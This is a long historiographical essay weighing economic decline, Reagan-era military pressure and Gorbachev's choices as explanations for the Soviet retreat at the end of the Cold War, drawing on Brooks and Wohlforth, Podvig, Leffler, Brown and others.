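Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP and about 40 per cent of the state budget. The true figure is uncertain, and Soviet leaders disagreed about it. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, argued that it was under 12 per cent of output. Gorbachev estimated it at 20 per cent, and one of his aides recorded that he once received a secret briefing that put it at about a third of national income.

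Military spending probably did not cause the slowdown. Trachtenberg (2014) points out in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that military spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, slightly less than the economy's 2.7 per cent. Military spending had also taken a larger share of output in the early 1950s, when the economy was growing fast. But the slowdown made the spending harder to bear. A government whose economy grows by 6 per cent a year can spend more on the military and still have plenty left for housing and food, but at 2 per cent it has to choose between them. The military share of output was also rising in the early and mid-1980s, according to the figures that Brooks and Wohlforth use.

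Supporting Eastern Europe had also become expensive. The Soviet Union sent its allies energy and raw materials and received manufactured goods in return, most of them too shoddy to sell in the West. The energy cost more to extract each year because Soviet producers had used up the easiest deposits. After the rise of Solidarity, Moscow also made large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. Growth in the region fell from an average of 3.2 per cent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 per cent in 1981-85. At a 1984 summit of the bloc's trade organisation, the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, lectured the allies on their responsibilities. The summit's final document instructed them to start "supplying the USSR with the products it needs".

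De Groot's *Disruption* (2024) adds the problem of debt. In the 1970s both blocs suffered slower growth, inflation and commodity price shocks. Until then, the superpowers had protected their own security by giving resources to their allies. According to the Munk School's summary of De Groot's argument (*Virtual Book Talk*, 2024), they now had to choose between supporting those allies and looking after their own economies. The United States came through the decade able to live beyond its means, and its allies could sell to its booming market. The East European governments were deep in debt, and the Kremlin could no longer afford to rescue them. Part of one chapter in *Disruption* covers the Volcker shock, the steep rise in American interest rates that began in 1979 and made dollar debts more expensive to carry.

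Szabo (2025), in *Michael De Groot. Disruption*, takes up De Groot's term "welfare empire" for this arrangement and notes that debts can divide its members. A government whose economy is merely growing slowly can ignore foreign opinion, but one that has to renew its loans needs its creditors' goodwill. This is more relevant to Poland or Hungary in 1989 than to the Soviet decisions of 1986-88. It also suggests that the Soviet position in the region was worse than the subsidies alone indicate, because Moscow was paying for allies who were coming to depend on the West. In the dissertation behind the book, De Groot called economic globalisation the key to the end of the Cold War, though he accepted that no single cause could explain it.

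### Fifty-one thousand computers

In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, and American ones made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many.

Soviet leaders had worried about their technological lag for decades. In the 1950s they had overcome it in missiles and thermonuclear weapons by concentrating money and scientists on them. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this method stopped working because Western companies changed how they developed technology. From the late 1970s research became so costly and risky that firms which had guarded their secrets began to share them. By one count, agreements between companies in information technology and biotechnology rose from between six and seven a year in 1970-75 to 271 a year in 1984-87. Many estimates put more than 90 per cent of all such alliances in the 1980s within Western Europe, Japan and North America. Companies were also spreading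 production across the countries where it was cheapest or best. The Soviet bloc had to make nearly everything for itself, including the electronics on which new weapons depended.

Espionage could not close the technology gap. Vladimir Putin, then a KGB officer, later recalled that agents who stole industrial secrets grew frustrated because Soviet factories could not use the information.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this isolation explains why Soviet leaders turned outward instead of squeezing consumers to pay for another crash programme. In 1987 the government legalised foreign direct investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it let foreigners own majority stakes in joint ventures. But Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and Soviet officials understood that only a milder foreign policy would get the restrictions lifted.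 They hoped that retrenchment would save money and give them access to Western technology.

This is the most original part of the argument, and there is less evidence for it than for the rest. Gorbachev certainly told sceptics that a milder foreign policy would bring in Western technology and capital. It is less clear how much this prospect influenced him, since he began large unilateral cuts without a firm promise of either.

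### What the Politburo thought it could afford

On 4 October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had to prevent the next round of the arms race. He said it would lose that round because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He had some reason to exaggerate because he was arguing for a policy, but he was speaking in private to people with access to the same information. Brooks and Wohlforth find that his statements about the military burden closely match what specialists later worked out. Vadim Medvedev, another member of the Politburo, recalled that the leadership had assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen.

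Brooks and Wohlforth see the same sense of limits in the Soviet decision not to invade Poland in 1980-81. They call it a private revocation of the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to keep its allies communist by force. A KGB veteran remembered Andropov saying in 1980 that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted".

At the Politburo meeting of 10 December 1981, Andropov warned his colleagues about Western sanctions and said that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". Trachtenberg notes that nobody contradicted him. The Politburo also refused to promise General Jaruzelski help if his crackdown failed, even though he might not have acted without that promise. Trachtenberg takes this to mean that the Soviet leadership may have made the decisive change in its policy towards Eastern Europe while Brezhnev was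 still in power.

The historian Mark Kramer, who presented the transcript to English-speaking readers, thought Andropov's remark about Solidarity was an anomaly. It is hard to say who is right, because Jaruzelski imposed martial law three days later and the Politburo never faced a Solidarity takeover. Leaders who want an ally to do an unpleasant job have good reason to insist that they won't do it themselves. The transcript is strong evidence that the Politburo thought an invasion too expensive in December 1981, but weaker evidence of what it would have done a year later if the Polish party had been collapsing.

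### Hard-liners who accepted the cuts

By 2000 many scholars had attributed the Soviet retreat to new thinking. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these ideas gained influence largely because the economy was failing, and that officials would have been much less likely to accept them if it had been healthy. To test this, they look at officials who did not share the ideas. If new thinking had driven policy independently of decline, these officials should have wanted a quite different policy under the same economic conditions.

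Many of them wanted much the same thing. In 1999 an interviewer asked Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who had joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War. He said "Absolutely". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the general staff, hanged himself when the coup collapsed. He had written, with a retired diplomat, that by the mid-1980s the country no longer had the economic means to keep up its confrontation with NATO. Igor Belousov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, told a committee discussing START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, that "we need START like we need bread and water". Even Baklanov, who opposed Gorbachev's foreign policy throughout, later conceded that defence might have taken 15 per cent of output.

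The order of events also helps their case. Gorbachev first raised military spending in his five-year plan for 1986-90 and tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. He expected faster growth to pay for this, and turned to large unilateral cuts only in 1988, when the growth had not come. By then the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent, and the government's internal debt from 20 to 36 per cent. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. The Politburo then discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence. Gorbachev refused to publish it, because people who knew it would think the cut absurdly small.

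But this sequence also raises a problem for Brooks and Wohlforth. The CIA estimated that the economy was still growing by 1.3 to 2.1 per cent a year in 1987-89. As they acknowledge, Gorbachev's own programme helped to cause the financial crisis that came on top of the slowdown. Decline pushed him to act and may have shaped his ideas, but his actions then increased the economic pressure. A more cautious leader might have had a smaller deficit in 1988 and less reason to hurry.

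### English's reply

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, accused Brooks and Wohlforth of favouring material causes and excluding others, above all the influence of Gorbachev and the new thinkers around him. But he agreed with much of what they had found, including that the Soviet Union was the most overextended empire in modern history and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with committed conservatives. He called decline "clearly a necessary factor" in starting the reforms, but thought Brooks and Wohlforth were far from showing that it was sufficient.

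He mainly doubted that a weak economy puts much pressure on a dictatorship. Most of the Soviet leadership, he argued, had been corrupt, inattentive to economic trends and content to muddle through indefinitely. The Politburo faced far less pressure than a government in a pluralistic country would have. He also stressed that the reformers acted on ideals, and that old thinkers had delayed arms control where they could. He did not trust the later testimony of men like Yazov, who in his view had gone along with Gorbachev for their careers. He thought other hard-liners had good reason to hide any alternative they had favoured.

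Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that by 1999 hard-liners had the opposite incentive. Nostalgia for the Soviet Union was growing, so a hard-liner who had proposed a plan to save its position, only for Gorbachev to ignore it, had every reason to say so. They also cited the biography of Yazov that English had used against them. Its author, a fellow officer, wrote that Yazov had commissioned a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century and was most impressed by the large troop cut after the Crimean War.

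English offered one alternative, from an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the general staff. Gareev said that he and his superior had wanted to abandon dependent regimes in the Third World, stay out of Afghanistan and stop trying to match the American arsenal weapon for weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that in the same interview he said they had also wanted smaller armed forces and a reduced presence in Eastern Europe. Together, these proposals were a version of retrenchment. Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, but on Gorbachev's figures the armed forces already took 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

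Brooks and Wohlforth also said they had never meant that decline made retrenchment inevitable, only that it made retrenchment the most likely response. They complained that English did not say how probable he thought the alternatives were. But they gave no figure either, so it is hard to know how far apart the two sides are.

They conceded that their argument about endogeneity explains how new thinking became policy, and much less about where it came from. In this narrower version, the economy helps to explain why Gorbachev could win over sceptics, but not why he held the views he did or what he wanted besides a cheaper foreign policy.

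### A twenty-year-old problem

In *Ideology and the Cold War* (1999), Kramer raised a difficulty about timing. Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards contain many worried remarks about Soviet relative power, yet Kramer thought that Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko would never have considered the liberalising steps that Gorbachev took.

Brooks and Wohlforth answered that these leaders had felt the pressure too, and had responded by holding down the growth of military spending and staying out of Poland. It took several more years of bad economic figures to overcome their reluctance to go further. Some delay is reasonable, since a trend takes time to recognise, but Trachtenberg shows that Soviet leaders had known about the problem for much longer than that.

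The CIA announced in January 1964 that Soviet growth had fallen from between 6 and 10 per cent in the 1950s to below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests accounted for part of the drop, and growth recovered somewhat, but it never returned to its old rate. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, covered nearly all the defects of the planning system in a 1965 speech. Brezhnev described the country's economic troubles to the Central Committee in December 1972. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Gorbachev, recorded a prominent Soviet industrial figure's reaction in his diary: "The speeches get nicer and nicer, while things get worse and worse." The man said this aloud in a crowd of Central Committee members, and nobody turned to look. Andropov considered the CIA's figures on the Soviet economy more reliable than his own government's.

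So the leadership knew about the decline for about twenty years before it made the large cuts. Trachtenberg suggests that it had been pulling back for much of that time. He points out that Moscow advised the Portuguese communists against their bid for power in 1975, discouraged the Italian party from entering government and refused to fight for its Arab allies in the war of 1973. On this view, Gorbachev sped up a change that was already under way.

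The economic argument has some merit, but the same leadership sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979. Trachtenberg treats the invasion as a reluctant attempt to avoid losing the country, and he may be right about the motive. Still, an economic explanation that fits both the invasion and the decision two years later to stay out of Poland does little to predict what a government will do in a particular year.

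Most people who understood the Soviet decline at the time did not expect it to end in retreat. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1979 that a Soviet Union with a strong army and poor prospects might try to seize the Persian Gulf oil fields. Richard Pipes, who had advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, thought in 1984 that Soviet leaders would always prefer an aggressive foreign policy to facing their problems at home. The diplomat and historian George Kennan was one of the few who expected moderation. Trachtenberg finds that the pessimists mostly asserted their view without historical evidence, so they may have reasoned badly. Still, if so many informed people expected the opposite, retrenchment was a less obvious response to decline than it looks in hindsight.

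### Pressure to cut, and what it leaves open

Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger case about the pressure to retrench. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko all tried to restrain military spending, and both the conservative and the free-market alternatives to Gorbachev's economic programme involved even deeper cuts in the cost of empire. Nobody has yet found a serious plan for continuing the old policy. Economic decline best explains why such different people accepted that this policy cost too much.

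Economic decline is much less useful for explaining when the Soviet retreat happened. The Soviet economy was not about to collapse in 1985. If Andropov had lived another five years, he might well have kept trimming the budget and postponing the larger decisions, as his predecessors had done since the 1960s. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter, came fairly close to predicting the timing when he told Congress in 1979 that "something has to give" and that a new, well-established Politburo might accept more radical policies by the mid-1980s. But his forecast depended on a change of leaders as well as on the growth figures.

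Economic decline also left open what form the retreat would take. A government that cannot afford its army can negotiate matching American cuts, or it can cut unilaterally and hope for something in return. Gorbachev moved from the first course to the second. In Eastern Europe he wanted to spend less on Moscow's allies, but Brooks and Wohlforth believe he would have been happy to keep them if their citizens had not organised against their governments. High subsidies gave Moscow a good reason to send the Polish government less oil, but did not require it to let Solidarity replace that government.

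Economic decline explains political liberalisation less well than it explains the rest of the Soviet retreat. Trachtenberg cites China as evidence that events could have gone very differently. Its leaders opened the planned economy to markets and foreign investment but kept the party's monopoly on power, by military force when necessary. Soviet conservatives such as Yegor Ligachev also wanted lower military spending, and a cheaper foreign policy did not require competitive elections or the release of political prisoners.

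Releasing Orlov or letting refuseniks leave saved the Soviet government almost no money. So economic need could have led to such concessions only indirectly, through a bargain like the one Soviet diplomats accepted at Madrid.

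## Did Western military pressure bring the retreat about?

Brooks and Wohlforth describe the cost of competing with the West as a burden that grew as the Soviet economy slowed. People who credit Ronald Reagan with winning the Cold War add that his administration deliberately increased that burden until Moscow gave up. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes George H. W. Bush's 1992 version of this claim: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked."

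The claim rests on three policies. From 1981 Reagan greatly increased the defence budget. On 23 March 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based shield that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. From late 1983 NATO stationed American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet Union's medium-range SS-20s.

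### The case for pressure

The political scientist Henry Nau, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, made the case that it did in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution. Reagan, he argues, knew in 1981 that he was too weak to bargain. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told him that the United States could not have helped the Poles if Soviet troops had invaded, and Reagan answered that it must never be in that position again. So he put rearmament and economic recovery first, stated the terms he wanted, and waited. In November 1981, for example, he offered the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own.

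By 1984 the American economy had recovered and Soviet leaders expected Reagan to win a second term. Nau calls SDI Reagan's "trump card" because it showed Soviet leaders that they could not win the arms race without depriving their economy of resources it needed. He also thinks the pressure helped bring Gorbachev to power, since the Soviet leadership needed someone who could reform the country.

In Nau's account, each threat came with an offer, and SDI came with a promise to share the technology. He doesn't claim that threats alone were enough. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) place him in the "Reagan Victory School" and note that he gives weight to Reagan's ideological confidence as well as to American power.

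His best evidence is Gorbachev's "limit of our capabilities" warning, which he dates to October 1985. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, trace what is evidently the same remark to notes that Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev took on 4 October 1986. The later date makes the remark a less direct reaction to Reagan's first term, but the remark still shows that Gorbachev feared the competition. On the same occasion, Gorbachev compared the Pershing IIs to "a gun pressed to our temple".

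If Nau is right, Soviet records should show heavy spending in response to the American programmes. Officials who wanted to keep competing should have lost the argument because of those programmes, and Soviet concessions should have followed the pressure reasonably soon.

### What the Soviet Union built in reply

For years the evidence on SDI consisted mostly of recollections, which contradict one another. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the party secretary for the defence industry, who kept copies of official documents and notes from the time.

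The papers show almost no reaction at first. The commission that oversaw the arms industry planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything connected to Reagan's speech. Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, studied lasers and other directed-energy weapons and concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

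The large Soviet response to SDI came on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office. The leadership approved two packages of research, one mainly on ground-based missile defence and the other on weapons in space, to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own defence system. Podvig's findings count against Nau's description of this as a ruinous race. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The Moscow missile defence system and Skif, a planned anti-satellite laser, both dated from the 1970s. The space package also included the Mir space station and the Soviet shuttle, probably because their managers thought the anti-SDI label would protect their funding. Most of the new projects never got beyond paper research, and Podvig thinks it unlikely that the whole effort measurably strained the economy.

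Soviet planners soon turned to cheaper ways of defeating a missile shield. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for countermeasures, and the Defence Council received detailed plans the following July. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn their fuel faster, rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot, or split into several stages early in flight to give the defence more targets. The Soviet Union carried out none of these missile measures. It planned to use them only if arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

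Total Soviet military spending gives Nau somewhat more support, since its share of output was rising in these years and Gorbachev at first raised it further. Some of this increase may have been a response to the American build-up as a whole, but very little of it can have been due to SDI, which according to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, caused "only an acceptable small rise in defense spending".

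Nau could fairly object that Gorbachev was worried about future costs. Hunt and Reynolds report that even a limited response to SDI would have cost $30-40 billion, when the war in Afghanistan was costing $4 billion a year. Podvig calls the countermeasures relatively inexpensive. Both descriptions may be right if the larger sum covered many years and depended on the Americans deploying a shield. Podvig argues that the countermeasure plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. But the Politburo made its main concession in February 1987, five months before the plans were ready, so the dates fit his argument only loosely. Still, Gorbachev could plausibly have sought an agreement to avoid a future expense, and the lack of actual Soviet spending in response to SDI does not rule this out.

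### Who gained from SDI in Moscow

Podvig finds that SDI mostly encouraged the Soviet officials who wanted to keep competing and did little to discredit them. Defence-industry managers welcomed the American programme because they could use it to promote projects they already wanted. In July 1985 some political and military leaders had serious doubts about a Soviet missile shield, but they had no alternative to offer. They had one after Gorbachev and Reagan met in Geneva that November and arms talks began to look promising.

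SDI helped Skif's supporters get resources, and the negotiations gave its opponents a reason to end it. In 1985 the government ordered the project's designers to fly a mock-up early. After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders saw that testing weapons in orbit would undermine their demand to keep weapons out of space, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that most resembled weapons tests. The Politburo allowed the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

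The Soviet high command suffered its worst political setback of these years because of a civilian flight, not Western military pressure. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a light aircraft through the Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers, including the defence minister, and promote men more open to his policies.

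Soviet participants have mostly denied that American pressure decided anything. "We were not afraid of SDI," Gorbachev said in 1999, and Chernyaev thought the American build-up had perhaps played no role. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, relies on such statements, though he concedes that many other Soviet officials and officers said the opposite. Gorbachev and his advisers had an obvious interest in denying that the Americans had beaten them, and Gorbachev was certainly worried about SDI in Geneva. He argued there that it would allow an American first strike, and when Reagan called it purely defensive, he shouted "Do you take us for idiots?"

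Marshals Yazov and Akhromeev are better witnesses for Nau because they disliked Gorbachev's course. But the confrontation they thought unaffordable had been going on for four decades, so their testimony does not show how much Reagan contributed beyond the costs that had built up before him.

### The same pressure on Andropov and Chernenko

Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union from November 1982 to February 1984, and Konstantin Chernenko from then until March 1985. Both faced the American build-up, SDI and the new missiles, and neither retreated much. Andropov proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended Soviet anti-satellite tests in August 1983, but this continued an older Soviet campaign. When the first American missiles arrived that autumn, his negotiators walked out of the arms talks. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*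 says that Andropov's government responded to Reagan by strengthening its own forces. The article is a polemic against Reagan's admirers, but it agrees with Podvig on the lack of concessions.

In November 1984 Chernenko's government agreed to return to negotiations. This was something of a retreat, since Soviet diplomats had left because of the American missiles and came back with the missiles still in place. But Podvig finds no significant change in the Soviet position since 1983, and the United States also made a concession by agreeing to put space weapons on the agenda.

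So Western military pressure was not enough on its own to bring about the retreat, though it may have worked slowly. Nau suggests that it helped bring Gorbachev to power, which would explain the delay, but little direct evidence supports this. When the Politburo chose Gorbachev, one member did say that the country could not postpone dealing with its economic problems, but those problems were much older than SDI.

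Archie Brown and Robert Patman argued over this point in 2007. Brown, an Oxford specialist on Soviet politics, published an article and a book that year that put Gorbachev's role well above Reagan's. Gaut, in *Rewriting the history of the end of the Cold War*, thought the book proved this. Patman replied, in the journal that published the article, that Brown gave Reagan too little credit for the change in Soviet policy.

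In an earlier article, Patman discussed the view that Soviet society generally recognised the need for reform by the early 1980s, so that Gorbachev "uncorked" change more than he began it. If that is right, Reagan did not create the demand for reform, though he may have strengthened the people who wanted to act on it. Brown's position fits the record of 1982-85 better, because the pressure was then at its height and Soviet policy barely moved. Brown (2020) adds in *Learning from the End of the Cold War* that if the tensions of Reagan's first term had continued, no Soviet leader could have survived losing Eastern Europe. Nobody can test this, but it is a reasonable guess, given that the Politburo's members had worried about Western intentions all their lives.

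### The war scare and Reagan's change of approach

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing about 270 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Hunt and Reynolds write that the KGB warned the Kremlin that the exercise might be cover for a surprise attack, and that Moscow overreacted. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, later admitted that Washington had failed to grasp how anxious the Soviets were.

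Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never seriously believed an attack was coming. But Reagan believed they had been frightened, and his belief is what matters for his policy. In a diary entry that Leffler quotes, he wrote that he was surprised so many senior Soviet officials were "genuinely afraid" of the United States.

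On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave one of his most conciliatory speeches so far, in which he imagined an American and a Soviet couple meeting by chance and discovering that they both cared about family, home and peace. Hunt and Reynolds attribute the speech to his shock over Able Archer. The scare can't be the whole explanation, because he had been moving in this direction for some time. In April 1983 he complained in his diary that some of his staff opposed any approach to the Soviets. He wrote that he was hard-line and would never appease, but that he wanted to show the Soviets that a better world was possible. He had also written privately to Soviet leaders since his first year in office, as part of what War on the Rocks calls the "quiet diplomacy" half of his strategy.

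Reagan's advisers disagreed about what the strategy was for. A directive he signed in January 1983 aimed to reverse Soviet expansion, encourage change inside the Soviet Union and negotiate. In November 1983 his senior officials began meeting over Saturday breakfasts to clarify the policy. According to Jack Matlock, who organised the meetings, they agreed not to seek military superiority or try to bring down the Soviet system. Pressure was supposed to get Soviet leaders to negotiate. By the end of 1984 it had achieved very little by this standard, and the new, friendlier approach had not achieved much either.

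Reagan made the speech fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, so his turn wasn't simply a response to a more agreeable opponent. That answers one objection to giving engagement any credit.

### Reykjavik and the "package"

Gorbachev and Reagan met four times between November 1985 and mid-1988. In Geneva they jointly declared that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to meet again, though they settled nothing about weapons.

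At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and to eliminate Soviet and American medium-range missiles in Europe. In return he wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine research on space weapons to laboratories. He presented this as a single package. He and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish ballistic missiles, and perhaps all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories" and the meeting ended without an agreement.

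Nau's side holds that SDI led Gorbachev to negotiate and make an extraordinary offer. Podvig argues instead that Soviet leaders already wanted reductions, and tried to limit SDI because they thought cuts would be unsafe if the Americans could later build a shield. Gorbachev's briefing papers support this, warning that without limits on SDI, cuts would help the United States gain a decisive advantage. On that evidence, SDI was an obstacle to an agreement that Gorbachev wanted for other reasons.

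Washington's hard line after the summit also kept it from learning of a Soviet concession. On 30 October the Politburo privately decided that it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space. It told its diplomats not to reveal this until the Americans explained what they meant by a laboratory. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wanted to discuss which tests the ABM Treaty allowed, but Weinberger persuaded Reagan to rule out any new limits. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, therefore never disclosed the Politburo's decision.

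### Why Gorbachev gave way in 1987

The breakthrough came on 26 February 1987, when the Politburo agreed to "untie the package" and negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released the memorandum in which Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, recommended this the day before. Yakovlev pointed out that Reagan was in trouble over the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, and argued that Moscow had to make a bold move if it wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. He also wanted to offset the bad impression that resuming Soviet nuclear tests would make in Europe. He did not argue that the Soviet Union could not afford to compete.

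The pressure argument does not easily explain why Gorbachev hurried to reach an agreement with Reagan. Reagan's opponents had won control of the Senate in November 1986, and he himself feared for SDI's funding. If American strength had been driving Soviet policy, Gorbachev would have had reason to wait. Leffler offers a good explanation for the hurry: Gorbachev believed that Americans trusted Reagan, so any treaty he signed would win approval in Washington. A more liberal president might have wanted the same agreement but failed to get it through the Senate.

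Gorbachev gave up a great deal to get the treaty. In April 1987 he offered Shultz the elimination of shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had deployed about 160 and the United States none. Shultz's instructions required him to ask that the United States be allowed to build some. Gorbachev also agreed to destroy 239 new SS-23 missiles, which by Soviet figures had too short a range for the treaty to cover. NATO governments took until June to accept the elimination of both classes, partly because Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, feared that it would weaken nuclear deterrence. In late August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give up West Germany's own Pershing missiles.

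Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Gorbachev also accepted more far-reaching on-site inspection than the Americans wanted.

The best case for military pressure is NATO's deployment of missiles in Western Europe. The INF Treaty closely followed the zero option, which Pentagon officials had regarded in 1981 as a public relations gesture. Without the deployments, NATO would have had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade. The Pershings could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and the National Security Archive finds that Soviet commanders supported the treaty because they considered these missiles the most threatening weapons of all. The case for SDI is much weaker, because the Soviets dropped their demand for limits on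 it and signed the treaty without any.

### Pressure and engagement together

Leffler concludes that negotiation mattered more than intimidation, and describes Reagan as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". He observes that American strength and Soviet economic weakness had coincided before without ending the Cold War. He is persuasive about SDI and the general build-up, but too dismissive of NATO's missile deployment. Reagan could hardly have charmed Gorbachev into destroying more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did if NATO had deployed none.

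Even Leffler's case for engagement depends partly on Reagan's reputation for toughness, which protected him from the charge that he was giving too much away. Some of his allies disliked the INF Treaty anyway, but they could not easily call him soft on communism. Pressure and engagement did work together in this respect, but the effect was on American politics and did not depend on bankrupting the Soviet Union. Nau's own account, in which Reagan paired each threat with offers, is consistent with this, but much less so with the popular claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union.

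None of this explains much about 1989 or 1991. Gates recalled that when Reagan left office in January 1989, nobody in the American government was predicting free elections in Eastern Europe or the break-up of the Soviet Union. Western policy had its clearest effect on the arms agreements of 1987, and even that effect depended on a Soviet leader willing to respond. Chernenko had faced the same missiles and also received friendly letters from Reagan, but he conceded little more than a return to the talks.

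## What did Gorbachev choose, and did Helsinki influence him?

When Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev inherited a slowing economy and a confrontation with Ronald Reagan. Within four years he had agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, announced large unilateral troop cuts and let political prisoners out of the camps. Archie Brown, who ranks Gorbachev's role well above Reagan's, attributes the change to a new leader, new ideas and the great power that the Soviet system gave its general secretary. He thinks the change required all three. Some officials had held the ideas for years without being able to act on them, and earlier general secretaries had used the power of the office to keep things as they were.

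In *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Brown (2021) gives the history of the word "pluralism" as an example. Soviet writers rarely used it, and then only as an insult. Only the general secretary could make it respectable. In 1987 Gorbachev began to speak well of "socialist pluralism". When the word appeared in a draft of one of his speeches that October, Heydar Aliyev complained to the Politburo that it was an ideological term from the West. Gorbachev removed him from the Politburo before the end of the year.

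Brown's explanation depends on a counterfactual, that another leader with the same office and the same problems would have acted differently.

### The other candidates in March 1985

Chernenko's death left the Politburo with ten full members, five of them in their seventies, as NZPA-AP's *Half of Politburo over 70* reported that week. Gorbachev was 54. Krechetnikov (2005), writing for the BBC, names Grigory Romanov as Gorbachev's main rival. Romanov was 61, supervised the defence industry and had the army's support, but he lost an important ally when the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died in December 1984. Viktor Grishin, who ran the Moscow party organisation, had drawn up a list for a new Politburo that left Gorbachev out.

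Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, decided the succession. Alexander Yakovlev says he carried an offer from Gromyko's son to Gorbachev that Gromyko would nominate him in return for the largely ceremonial post of head of state. By Yakovlev's account, Gorbachev replied that he "knew how to keep his promises". The story gives Yakovlev an important role, which is a reason for some caution, but Gromyko did nominate Gorbachev and did become head of state that summer. Gorbachev also moved fast. Brown (2010) notes in *When Gorbachev Took Charge* that he called and chaired a Politburo meeting on the evening of Chernenko's death and became head of the funeral commission, a job that had gone to the next leader the previous two times.

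When the Politburo met the next day, Romanov and Grishin both spoke in Gorbachev's favour. According to the *Minutes of a CC CPSU Politburo Session Nominating Gorbachev for General Secretary* (1985), Gromyko praised his energy and his way with people, and the prime minister, Nikolai Tikhonov, called him the first Central Committee secretary with a good grasp of economics. Mikhail Solomentsev liked Gorbachev's "spirit of innovation", but added that he kept unswervingly to the party's course. Romanov was confident that Gorbachev would provide continuity, and none of these men asked for a new foreign policy.

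The speakers knew the result in advance, so their speeches are poor evidence of what they privately thought. The speeches are better evidence of what a Soviet politician could safely say he wanted in a leader, which was vigour, competence and unity. Economic trouble may well have made an energetic man more attractive. If the Politburo had picked Gorbachev because it wanted a retreat, Soviet decline would largely explain his policies, but nothing in these speeches suggests that it picked him for that reason.

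Brown says we know from memoirs, interviews and archives what every other Politburo member of the time thought, and that none of them would have chosen democratisation or encouraged the East Europeans to expect more independence. Gromyko fits this description. In the 1970s he had assured his colleagues that "we are masters in this house", as Jussi Hanhimäki recalls in Hechenblaikner and Brait's *Freedom and Security* (2026), a volume on the Vienna follow-up meeting. Anatoly Adamishin, who worked under Gromyko, remembers in an essay in Kuvaldin's *Breakthrough to Freedom* (2009) that Gromyko thought there was nothing to discuss in talks on medium-range missiles, because the Soviet Union had them and the West did not.

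Romanov or Grishin would have faced the same budget as Gorbachev. They could have put off the larger decisions, as their predecessors had done, but they probably would have retrenched somewhat, since even hard-liners came to think the country could not afford the confrontation. Brown's counterfactual is much stronger on contested elections and Eastern Europe, where the decline did not force anyone to do what Gorbachev did.

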